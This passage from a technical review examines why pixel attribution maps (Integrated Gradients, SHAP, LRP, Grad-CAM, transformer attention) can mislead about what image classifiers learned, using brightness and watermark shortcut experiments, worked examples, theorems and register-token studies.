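The confounded networks clearly used brightness. They had also learned something about animals and vehicles, or they could not have reached 0.870 on images of normal lightness. On balanced data, where dark vehicles and bright animals misled them, their score fell to 0.643.

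Clark and colleagues then measured the share of attribution that went to the lightness channel. With aᴴ, aᴸ and aˢ for a pixel's scores in the three channels, and sums over all pixels,

RIL = Σ |aᴸ| / Σ ⅓( |aᴴ| + |aᴸ| + |aˢ| )

An RIL of 1 means that lightness receives an equal share of the attribution, one third, and an RIL of 3 would mean that it receives all of it. If attribution reflected what the networks had learned, RIL should rise in the confounded networks for both dark and bright images, since both reveal the class.

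Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values) and two variants of LRP all gave the lightness channel a higher share in bright images and a lower share in dark ones, whatever the training data. The brightness values alone show the same pattern, without any network. Training had some effect, since the gap between dark and bright images was wider for the confounded networks, especially with the αβ variant of LRP. Only the fifth method, Deconvolution, which is similar to the gradient but discards negative values during the backward pass, behaved as hoped. It showed no difference between dark, normal and bright images for the balanced and baseline networks, and slightly raised shares for both dark and bright images in the confounded ones.

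Much of the result follows from how the scores are calculated. If a linear model gives all three channels weights of equal size, hue and saturation both average 0.5, and the baseline is zero, then RIL is 0.75 for the dark images, 1 for the normal ones and 1.2 for the bright ones. This model has learned nothing and has no preference for lightness, but lightness's share rises with the image's brightness because the scores are multiplied by the pixel values.

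Besides overall brightness, the lightness channel carries most of the information about the outlines of animals and vehicles, so every network needs it to recognise objects. A large share of the attribution for lightness could therefore come from a network that measures mean lightness or from one that traces the outline of a wheel.

### Watermarks as a local comparison

Heat maps may fail on brightness only because brightness has no location. Clark and colleagues ran the same test on a local cue, a watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found in 2019 that a classifier's LRP heat maps for horses highlighted a photographer's mark, and the case became a standard demonstration that attribution can expose shortcuts.

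Clark and colleagues used 9,600 128×128-pixel pictures of cats and dogs and added a watermark, a pale translucent logo with text, to the upper part of some of them. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the confounded data, on half of each in the balanced data, and on none in the third version. Networks trained on the confounded data again relied on the shortcut, with an AUROC of 0.923 on confounded data and 0.790 on balanced data.

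For every test image there was a copy with the watermark and a copy without. The measure was the relative importance of the watermarked area (RIW), the average absolute score of a watermark pixel divided by the average absolute score of all pixels. Without a watermark in the image, RIW was near 1 for nearly every method and network. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Watermark in training | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
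|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| On half of each class | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Never | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. The difference between these two kinds of training was in the expected direction and far too consistent to be chance, but nobody could detect it by looking at one map. When all three kinds of training were compared, the kind of training explained 8% to 31% of the variance, mainly because the networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the highest scores. Anyone using the maps to look for shortcuts would therefore have found the strongest apparent evidence in networks that could not have learned this one.

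A simple edge filter, applied to the same cat pictures without any network, gave the watermark an RIW of 1.79, and the pixel values themselves gave 1.40. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience, meaning high brightness or strong contrast in the test image, mainly drives attribution, though they don't completely rule out that informativeness or novelty contributes.

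To separate brightness from contrast, they inverted the colour encoding, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 meant brightest, and repeated the training. The pictures were the same, the networks performed about equally well, and the absolute output of the edge filter did not change, but the pale watermark now had low values. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks and showed no visible shift for the third group. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, which suggests that these two methods respond more to edges.

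The mean-brightness model shows why such a reversal can happen. If zᵢ = 1 − xᵢ is the inverted value, the output becomes 1 − (z₁ + … + z_N)/N, and gradient times input gives pixel i the score −(1 − xᵢ)/N, so dark pixels now have the largest absolute scores. Inverting the encoding changes the zero baseline from black to white, so the method compares the same image with a different reference. The reversal is therefore good evidence that default settings shape the map, but weak evidence that the scores are wrong about the function. The change of baseline also can't explain the result for Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the input and still highlighted the watermark after every kind of training.

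### Explaining the function and explaining what was learned

Clark and colleagues argue that attributions do not primarily reflect the model's behaviour, but their accuracy figures give a reason to doubt this. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.898 on clean images, 0.871 when half of each class had the watermark, and 0.847 when it was mostly on dogs. If these networks had ignored the watermark, all three figures would have been about the same. The extra fall in the last case suggests that the watermark pushed the output towards "cat". A high attribution score on the watermark could therefore accurately reflect how the network responded to an unfamiliar object, although it would not show anything about what the network had learned to associate with dogs.

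The balanced networks had nearly the same AUROC on all three kinds of test data, so the watermark did little harm, but they may have had to process its pixels to cancel it. RIW adds up absolute values, so a network that cancels the watermark perfectly could still have a high RIW, just as the absolute scores in the row of eight grey pixels summed to 0.5 while the output was zero. It would help to know how much adding the watermark changed each network's class score, because a faithful attribution should track that change.

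Statisticians call an input that helps by cancelling noise a suppressor. Let x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal that separates the classes and n is noise unrelated to them. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. If s = 0.2 and n = 0.5, the scores are +0.7 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. On its own, x₂ contains no information about the class, but the model can't recover s without it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a linear problem of this kind and finds that many popular methods give the suppressor a non-zero score, while some that account for the correlation between the inputs give it zero. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats such non-zero scores as a defect of the methods. They are a defect for someone searching the inputs for signs of a disease, but x₂ does affect the output, so an explanation of the function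 that left it out would be false.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. They trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Shapley values computed by changing one input while leaving the others alone gave body mass index a score of zero, which is correct for the function. Shapley values computed by inferring unknown inputs from the known ones gave it some importance, because it correlates with inputs the model uses.

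Each version was better for a different purpose. On loan data, setting an applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values reduced the predicted risk of default much more when the first version ranked them. In a simulated search for genes that determine a drug response, the second version found more of the true genes. Chen and colleagues judge that most explanations should be true to the model.

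To identify a shortcut, one has to know that the network responds to the cue, which is a fact about the function, and that the cue was correlated with the label in training, which is a fact about the data. A heat map made from the function and a single image cannot show that correlation. For the watermark, one could check it by counting how many of the dog and cat images in the training data had one.

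Some methods use the training data to compute the scores. One replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the output. In the suppressor example, if the signal and the noise are uncorrelated, x₂ then gets zero, because n does not vary with s. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models. Its method fits a linear approximation near one image, as LIME does, and converts the weights into a pattern that reflects how the inputs vary in the data. On a benchmark of artificial images with known answers, it gave fewer false positives than the other methods tested. But it still assigns scores to pixels, so it would also fail to show that the mean-brightness model uses mean brightness.

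Attribution can mislead even about the function itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and that treat each term of an additive model separately, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. It shows that for flexible models such as neural networks, no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing when predicting how the output responds to a small change in one input. This is because networks with identical scores can behave in opposite ways near the image. The scores also depend on how the function behaves far from the image, on the way from the baseline. This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to linear models such as the two at the start of this section.

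Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. For overall brightness, that means making the same photograph lighter and darker and recording the model's output. The AUROC table for the lightness networks already includes a test of this kind. The drop from 0.968 to 0.643 revealed the shortcut without a heat map.

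## Outputs that depend on distant pixels jointly

In the mean-brightness model, brightening one pixel always has the same effect, whatever the rest of the image looks like. Other properties, such as whether a face is symmetric or whether two opposite corners match, depend on comparing distant parts of the image.

### The product of two pixels

Take two pixels at opposite ends of an image. Each is either light (+1) or dark (−1), with middle grey at 0, and the output is their product:

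f(x) = x₁x₂

Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂, the product of two distant pixels, where light is 1, middle grey is 0 and dark is −1. The output is 1 when both pixels are light or both are dark, and −1 when one is light and the other is dark. When both are light, the slope for x₁ is the value of x₂, which is 1, so gradient times input gives each pixel a score of 1. Replacing either pixel with the grey baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion also gives each pixel a score of 1.

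Integrated Gradients fades both pixels in together. At a fraction α of the way through the fade, the slope of the output with respect to x₁ is α. This averages ½ over the whole fade, and the same holds for x₂, so each pixel scores ½. The Shapley calculation instead adds the pixels one at a time, in both orders. The first pixel added changes nothing, because the product is still zero, and the second raises the output by 1. Each pixel is second in one of the two orders, so each again scores ½.

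Two other functions have the same Shapley values at this input:

| Output | Both light | One light, one grey | Both grey | One light, one dark | Shapley values when both are light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | ½ and ½ |
| g = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| m = max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |

The product f needs both pixels, while the maximum needs only one light pixel. The function g is additive, and each pixel contributes half of the output by being either lighter or darker than grey. Turning one pixel dark reverses the sign of f and leaves g unchanged, but the attribution map does not show this difference. Integrated Gradients also gives f and g identical scores.

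Occlusion does separate the three, with scores of 1, ½ and 0 per pixel. For the product, the two scores sum to 2, although greying out both pixels lowers the output by only 1. Such a mismatch suggests that pixels interact, and Brendel and Bethge used it to compare networks. But in a map of a whole image, the mismatch doesn't show which pixels interact.

A careful user could notice the joint dependence by comparing several maps. If the second pixel turns dark, Integrated Gradients gives both pixels −½ for the product. The first pixel's score has changed even though the pixel has not, which can't happen when the output is additive. But many heat maps show absolute values, and with absolute values f and g have the same Integrated Gradients map for all four combinations of light and dark.

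The baseline matters even more here than it did for brightness. A black baseline sets both pixels to −1, so their product is 1. If both pixels are light in the image, the product is also 1, so by completeness the scores must sum to zero. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each pixel exactly zero, so the map is empty even though turning either pixel dark would reverse the output.

### One score per pixel

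*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) argues that giving each pixel a single score is too restrictive. Its example is a photograph of a bicycle, which remains recognisable if any one pixel is missing but is much harder to recognise without a wheel or the drive chain. Each pixel of the wheel is unimportant on its own, so nobody can work out the wheel's importance from the importance of its pixels. The maximum in the table behaves in the same way, since greying out both light pixels removes the whole output but greying out only one leaves it unchanged.

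Two reasonable requirements for an attribution map provably conflict. A network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU is piecewise linear. The space of possible images divides into regions, and within each region the output is w·x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fixed. The first requirement, weak dependence, is that within a region the map depends only on w and b, not on the particular image. The plain gradient satisfies it, because the gradient is w.

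The second requirement is a loose form of completeness. The scores need not sum to anything, but some formula must recover the output from the map and the image together. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no map can satisfy both requirements. The reason is a count. An image of n pixels has n scores, but a linear function has n + 1 parameters, the n weights and the constant. Under weak dependence, the same n scores have to serve for every image in the region, and recovering all those outputs takes all n + 1 numbers. (The count takes for granted that nobody packs two numbers into the digits of one.)

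Their example for Integrated Gradients has two inputs. The output is x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. With a baseline of zero, the scores change as follows:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three points the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet Integrated Gradients ranks x₁ below x₂ at the first point, level with it at the second, and above it at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. Sensitivity and attribution differ again here because Integrated Gradients includes the first part of the path from the baseline, where x₂ contributed more.

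The conflict comes from the constant terms, and removing them doesn't solve the problem of joint dependence. Without constant terms, the gradient meets both requirements, because the output is exactly the sum of slope times pixel value. Four ReLU units without constants are enough to compute agreement between two pixels:

h(x) = ( |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| ) / 2

When each pixel is either +1 or −1, h equals their product. If the first pixel is 1 and the second is slightly dimmer, at 0.9, the output is 0.9 and the gradient is (0, 1). Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients therefore both give the first pixel a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.9. These scores sum to the output, but turning the first pixel dark, from 1 to −1, changes the output from 0.9 to −0.9. Shapley values divide the credit equally, at 0.45 each.

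As a remedy, Srinivas and Fleuret also score the constants inside the network:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

Here bₖ is the constant term of unit k. Because a unit combines many pixels, its score can represent a group of them, such as the pixels that form a wheel. The full set of scores meets both requirements. For display, however, the paper rescales the scores from all the layers and adds them into one heat map, which again has one number per pixel and which the paper describes as approximate. The method changes nothing for the function h, which has no constants to score.

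### Two shapes in opposite corners

The *XAI-TRIS* benchmark (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) includes a version of the product example. It uses artificial 64 by 64 images with noisy backgrounds and two possible shapes, a T near the top left and an L near the bottom right. In the linear task, each image contains one of the shapes, and the network has to identify which one.

In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, in opposite corners, and each shape either lightens or darkens the background where it sits. The image belongs to the first class if both shapes have the same effect, and to the second class if one lightens and the other darkens. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true. If lightening is written as +1 and darkening as −1, the product of the two signs gives the class.

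If the four combinations are equally common, each shape is lighter half the time in both classes. No single pixel then carries any information about the class, and a linear classifier can do no better than chance. Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network in the benchmark, but left the linear classifier out of the XOR task.

The test compared sixteen attribution methods against the known positions of the shapes, with edge detectors, which don't use the network, as a baseline. One measure, precision, takes as many top-scoring pixels as the shapes contain and gives the share that lie on the shapes. The other, earth mover's distance, is the effort needed to move the scores onto the shapes.

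Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) report in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* that the methods did not consistently highlight the shapes, and that edge detectors sometimes did better. This is partly because the background noise is smooth in half of the set-ups, so the pixels around a shape resemble the noise underneath it. A network can use these pixels as suppressors, to subtract that noise, but the benchmark counts attribution to them as an error.

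A perfect mark on the XOR task would not show that a map had revealed the rule, because both measures ignore the signs of the scores and depend only on whether the scores lie on the shapes. Let t and l stand for the two shapes, each equal to +1 if its shape is lighter and −1 if it is darker. A network that computes t·l solves the task, but a function that computes t² + l² is useless for it because its output is always 2. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides the credit equally between the two shapes for both functions, so both maps would get a perfect mark.

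Two later studies tried to reduce the errors. In one, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues removed the correlations between pixels before training, which is known as whitening. They compared five whitening techniques on 8 by 8 images. Averaged over all tasks and attribution methods, three of the five made the maps nearly as good as those for independent noise, but the benefit varied a good deal between attribution methods.

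Whitening can't repair the attribution map of an existing network, because a new network was trained on each set of whitened images. It also leaves the XOR rule unchanged, because the class depends on the product of the two shapes' signs, and those signs are already uncorrelated across the whole set of images.

The method of Gjølbye and colleagues, called PatternLocal, keeps the original network. They illustrate it with a small XOR problem in which two signals, s₁ and s₂, share a disturbance d:

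x₁ = s₁ + d,  x₂ = s₂ − d,  x₃ = d

The class is the sign of s₁s₂, and the ideal classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the disturbance exactly. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). The third input, x₃, contains no information about the class, but its slope is zero only if the two signals are equal. If the signals are +1 and −1, the slope for x₃ is twice as steep as for either of the other inputs.

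Converting the slopes to covariances reduces the score of x₃ to zero and makes the scores proportional to (s₂, s₁, 0). The covariances must be computed with the output of the local linear approximation, because each signal has zero covariance with the product s₁s₂ over the whole data set.

The derivation uses covariances from the whole data set, so it holds only for a wide neighbourhood. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs vary about equally in every direction, so the covariances are proportional to the original slopes and x₃ again gets a false score. In the simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues, the score for x₃ was almost zero.

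PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in the XOR task on the benchmark's 64 by 64 images. When Gjølbye and colleagues mixed more correlated noise into the background, the other methods got worse and PatternLocal stayed about the same. PatternLocal did less well when the shapes could appear anywhere, at any of four rotations, on a smooth background. The edge detectors were as good or better in that case, probably because the shapes have sharp outlines.

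The comparison also used an optimiser to tune the methods' settings on images with known answers, minimising the same earth mover's distance that the final test used. Users don't have this advantage with ordinary photographs, where the right answers aren't known. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while the plain gradient had none.

In a second test, on brain scans with artificial lesions, which method did better depended on the scoring. The earth mover's distance (lower is better) was 0.166 for PatternLocal and 0.101 for Integrated Gradients. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only scores above 0.9, it was 0.102 for PatternLocal and 0.166 for Integrated Gradients.

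PatternLocal thus handles suppressors well in the XOR task, but its ideal result, (s₂, s₁, 0), only identifies the two inputs that matter. A reader who sees those scores for one image still can't tell that the classifier multiplies the signals.

### A limit that applies to single pixels too

Scores can fail to predict what a network will do even when pixels don't interact. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, mentioned earlier in connection with brightness, applies even to a function of one pixel.

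Suppose someone wants to know whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise or lower the output, and decides by applying some rule to the attribution map. Let specificity be the probability that the rule answers "raise" when that is true, and sensitivity the probability that it answers "lower" when that is true. Both are worst-case figures, for the model on which the rule does worst. For any attribution method that is complete and treats the terms of an additive model separately,

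specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves ½ for each, and no rule can improve on that trade-off. The same bound applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as responding to a pixel and ignoring it.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the pixel can take a range of values around its current one, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the small range being considered. Second, the family of models is flexible enough to combine the local behaviour with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

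The proof constructs two models with the same scores but different local behaviour. Let the pixel's value be 1 and its baseline 0. The first model outputs x. The second rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls as 2 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the pixel's value, so every complete method gives the pixel a score of 1. Brightening the pixel slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. One can combine any score with any local behaviour by changing the function far from the pixel's value, so the scores alone give no information about local behaviour.

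Both models in this example are additive and depend on one place in the image, which is the case that suits heat maps best. The score correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the present value, but it doesn't determine what a further change would do. The gradient does determine this for sufficiently small changes, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because the gradient is not complete.

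A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took functions of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, and a baseline that meets certain conditions. The sign of the score gave the wrong direction for the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained convolutional networks that reached accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80% on three standard collections of small images. For a sample of pixels, they varied the brightness by up to 10% of its range in each direction and checked whether the output was higher on the brighter side. Predictions from Integrated Gradients and from SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, were close to random guessing. The plain gradient and LIME were no better on these images, although the theorem doesn't cover them. On tabular data, the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing.

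The image experiment is a harsh test, because few people use a heat map to find out what a 10% change in one pixel would do. The theorem is more widely relevant, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of inputs, and people do use heat maps to judge whether a network depends on a region such as a watermark.

Their advice to query the model repeatedly comes with a guarantee. To find out whether the output responds to a pixel at all, one gives the pixel n random values within a range δ and checks whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the output's slope never exceeds L, this test never raises a false alarm, and the probability that it misses a real response is

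(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the probability of missing a response after n runs of the network is 0.6ⁿ, so five runs detect it 92% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a response more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels that may act jointly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, because the test has to cover combinations of their values.

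A precise hypothesis is much cheaper to test. For two known pixels, four runs cover every combination of light and dark:

| Output | Both light | First light, second dark | First dark, second light | Both dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁x₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| g = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| m = max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The three functions that shared one Shapley map now have three different rows, and existing formulas can turn such runs into a score for the pair. It is hard to know which pair to test, because a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels.

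### The same objects in another arrangement

In photographs, the parts that matter jointly are usually objects. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, collect cases where rearranging the same objects changes the correct answer. A person wearing a stethoscope is probably a physician, but if only a small part of it touches them, they are probably a patient. A train is entering a tunnel if the engine is between the carriages and the tunnel, and leaving it if the carriages are in between. Whether lesions are clustered or widespread affects the stage of the disease and the choice of treatment.

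In Tomaszewska and Biecek's simplest example, the angle between two triangles determines the image's class. They argue that the usual heat maps would highlight the same two triangles in images of both classes. Naming the highlighted regions would not help, since the description would be "two triangles" each time. They call for explanations to move "from where to how", and compare spatial relations to the interaction terms in models of tabular data.

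A heat map doesn't show whether the network used the arrangement of the highlighted objects, even though a viewer can see that arrangement in the photograph underneath. If the map for "train entering a tunnel" highlights the engine, a carriage and the tunnel, the network may have used their order, or it may have added up separate evidence for each. The second possibility is realistic, since BagNets classify ordinary photographs well in that way.

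The highlighted parts can also change with the classes the network has to tell apart. Tomaszewska and Biecek expect that if a network only has to tell rollerblades from shoes, the map will highlight the wheels, but if it has to tell rollerblades from cats, the map will highlight both the shoes and the wheels. Neither map would show whether the classification depends on the wheels being attached to the shoes.

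Another example is a table with all four legs attached to the same side. It has every part of a normal table, but it would fall over. One network might classify it as a table and another might not, yet both could produce identical heat maps for a photograph of a normal table.

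## Networks that move information away from its place in the image

Grad-CAM and the attention maps used to explain vision transformers take their scores from a deep layer of the network. Software then overlays those scores on the image as if each position described the pixels beneath it. But a network can classify images well without keeping information in place, so a deep-layer position over the sky may depend on a dog elsewhere in the image.

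### The region behind a deep unit

In a convolutional network, a unit in the first layer depends on a small square of pixels, often 3 by 3. Each later layer combines neighbouring units, so the square grows. This square is the unit's receptive field, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and sₗ is its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step.

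In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells with centres 16 pixels apart. The formula gives each cell a receptive field 196 pixels wide, so a cell near the middle can depend on about three quarters of a 224 by 224 photograph. Later networks have larger fields. The article's accompanying software library, *receptive field*, lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of its usual input, and 1,311 for Inception-v3, more than four times the width of its usual input.

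Pixels inside the receptive field don't all have the same influence. If three layers of width-3 filters process a row of pixels and every filter weight is 1, the output depends on seven pixels, with total weights of 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1, because the middle pixel reaches the output by seven paths and the outermost pixels by one each. In two dimensions, the centre outweighs a corner by 49 to 1.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove that under simplifying assumptions these weights approach a bell curve as layers are added. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. In a network that labels street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but the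 effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after.

This result partly supports Grad-CAM, since a deep cell usually depends most on the pixels near it. But the effective field is an average over many inputs, so a distant pixel can still matter in a particular photograph.

### Importance in a region the network cannot use

Grad-CAM can also misplace importance because it weights every position in a feature map by the same average gradient. Suppose a feature map has two cells, top and bottom, both with activation 1, and the output is twice the top cell's activation. The gradient is 2 for the top cell and 0 for the bottom one, so the average is 1, and Grad-CAM gives both cells a score of 1.

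Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a network in which certain pixels could not affect the output. They modified VGG-16 by permanently setting to zero the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of the last feature maps to the rest of the network. The lowest remaining row is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the photograph, and its receptive field extends another 98 pixels down, to pixel row 170. The 54 rows of pixels below that, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network had the right class among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the unmodified VGG-16.

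The test used two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unusable strip. One set combined pairs of ImageNet photographs, and an image generator produced the other. The measure was

μ = ‖scores in the bottom 54 rows‖ / ‖all scores‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. A correct map has μ = 0, and a completely even map has μ = 0.49.

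| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| EigenCAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM's μ of 0.227 means that only about 5% of the sum of its squared scores lay in the part of the image that the network could not use. Even so, a viewer would often have seen the lower animal highlighted and concluded that it contributed to the output.

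HiResCAM avoids this error by multiplying each cell by its own gradient, which would give the two cells in the example above scores of 2 and 0. But its maps were blank over 61% of the image, even though the network was unable to use only 24% of it. The rows that were blank in the maps but usable by the network affected the output through cells higher up, and HiResCAM assigned their importance to the positions of those cells. Using a separate gradient for each cell therefore doesn't correct for the size of the receptive field.

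Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network with one convolutional layer of V filters, a pooling layer and one linear layer. The linear weights for the lower half are zero, and all other weights are random with variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position is at least

(V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here m is the patch of pixels under the filter, and the feature maps measure h by w before pooling and h′ by w′ after it. The bound is the same in both halves of the image. It is positive for every patch that is not completely black, and it rises with the patch's brightness.

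The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it covers only untrained networks. With random weights, the sum inside Grad-CAM is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average is positive.

### One step of self-attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position. Most designs add a class token, which belongs to no patch and which the network uses for its final output. Every layer then updates all the tokens by self-attention. From each token xᵢ, the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ by multiplying it by three learned matrices. The update is

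αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₕ exp(qᵢ·kₕ/√d)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + W Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

where d is the length of the query and W is another learned matrix. The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1, so each token receives a weighted average of the values of all the tokens, however far apart their patches are. Real networks run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

Suppose three patches show sky, grass and a dog, and the value is 1 for the dog and 0 for the others. If the sky token's query gives scores of 0, 0 and 1.1 with the three keys, the exponentials are 1, 1 and 3, and the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The sky token gains 0.6 units of "dog" in a single layer, so a map of the tokens' "dog" content would highlight the sky.

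Once a network has moved information away from its place in the image, no later step has to move it back. In a standard vision transformer, reordering the patch tokens after the network has added their position embeddings does not change the final class token.

An attention map usually shows the attention weights from the class token to each patch token in the last layer, averaged over the heads. These weights show which tokens the class token drew on, but not which patches the information in those tokens came from.

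### Background tokens that describe the whole image

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, investigated bright spots in plain background areas of attention maps. They worked mainly with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on photographs without labels. Most of its output tokens had a norm (vector length) between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. In the largest model, which has 40 layers, these high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 and only after a third of training. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

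To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict facts about the image from one token at a time:

| Prediction | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

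High-norm tokens were worse than other tokens for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. A patch of plain background can't show what type of car is in the photograph, so if its token encodes the type, that information must have come from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image.

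To fix this, they added registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the network discards at the end. When they trained models with four registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. An algorithm that finds objects from the patch tokens improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one collection of photographs. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the same algorithm did slightly worse with registers, dropping from 38.8% to 37.1%.

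Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, obtained the effect without retraining. They found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP appeared to cause the high norms. By copying each neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and setting it to zero at all other tokens, they could move the high norms anywhere in the image and arrange them in the shape of a heart.

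Moving the high norms to an added blank token made the attention maps clean, and DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere, however, reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%. The network therefore depends on this activity occurring somewhere, but its position in the image has little to do with the evidence.

### Findings from 2026

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on more networks. It confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 and found high-norm tokens in some small models, though not in the smallest DINOv2. Bright spots in attention maps did not always coincide with high norms. The pattern changed in networks that process the image at several resolutions. In one of these, PVT, high-norm tokens predicted their own position perfectly but predicted the class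 less well than ordinary tokens did.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose instead that high-norm tokens mainly carry texture and background structure, while registers carry information about objects. Disabling the five most active features in the registers reduced the similarity of the network's representation to the original by 48%, while doing the same in high-norm tokens reduced it by 0.3%. However, disabling the five least active register features reduced it by 47%, so the drop is little evidence of what any of those features represents. The study also covered only the smallest DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no clear outliers.

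Registers may not be enough to put the maps right. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by the similarity between its token and the class token. For convolutional networks, which have no class token, they used the average of all positions instead. They then counted how often the highest-scoring patch lay inside a box around the object:

| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
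|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Images and captions | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Images only (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | not tested |

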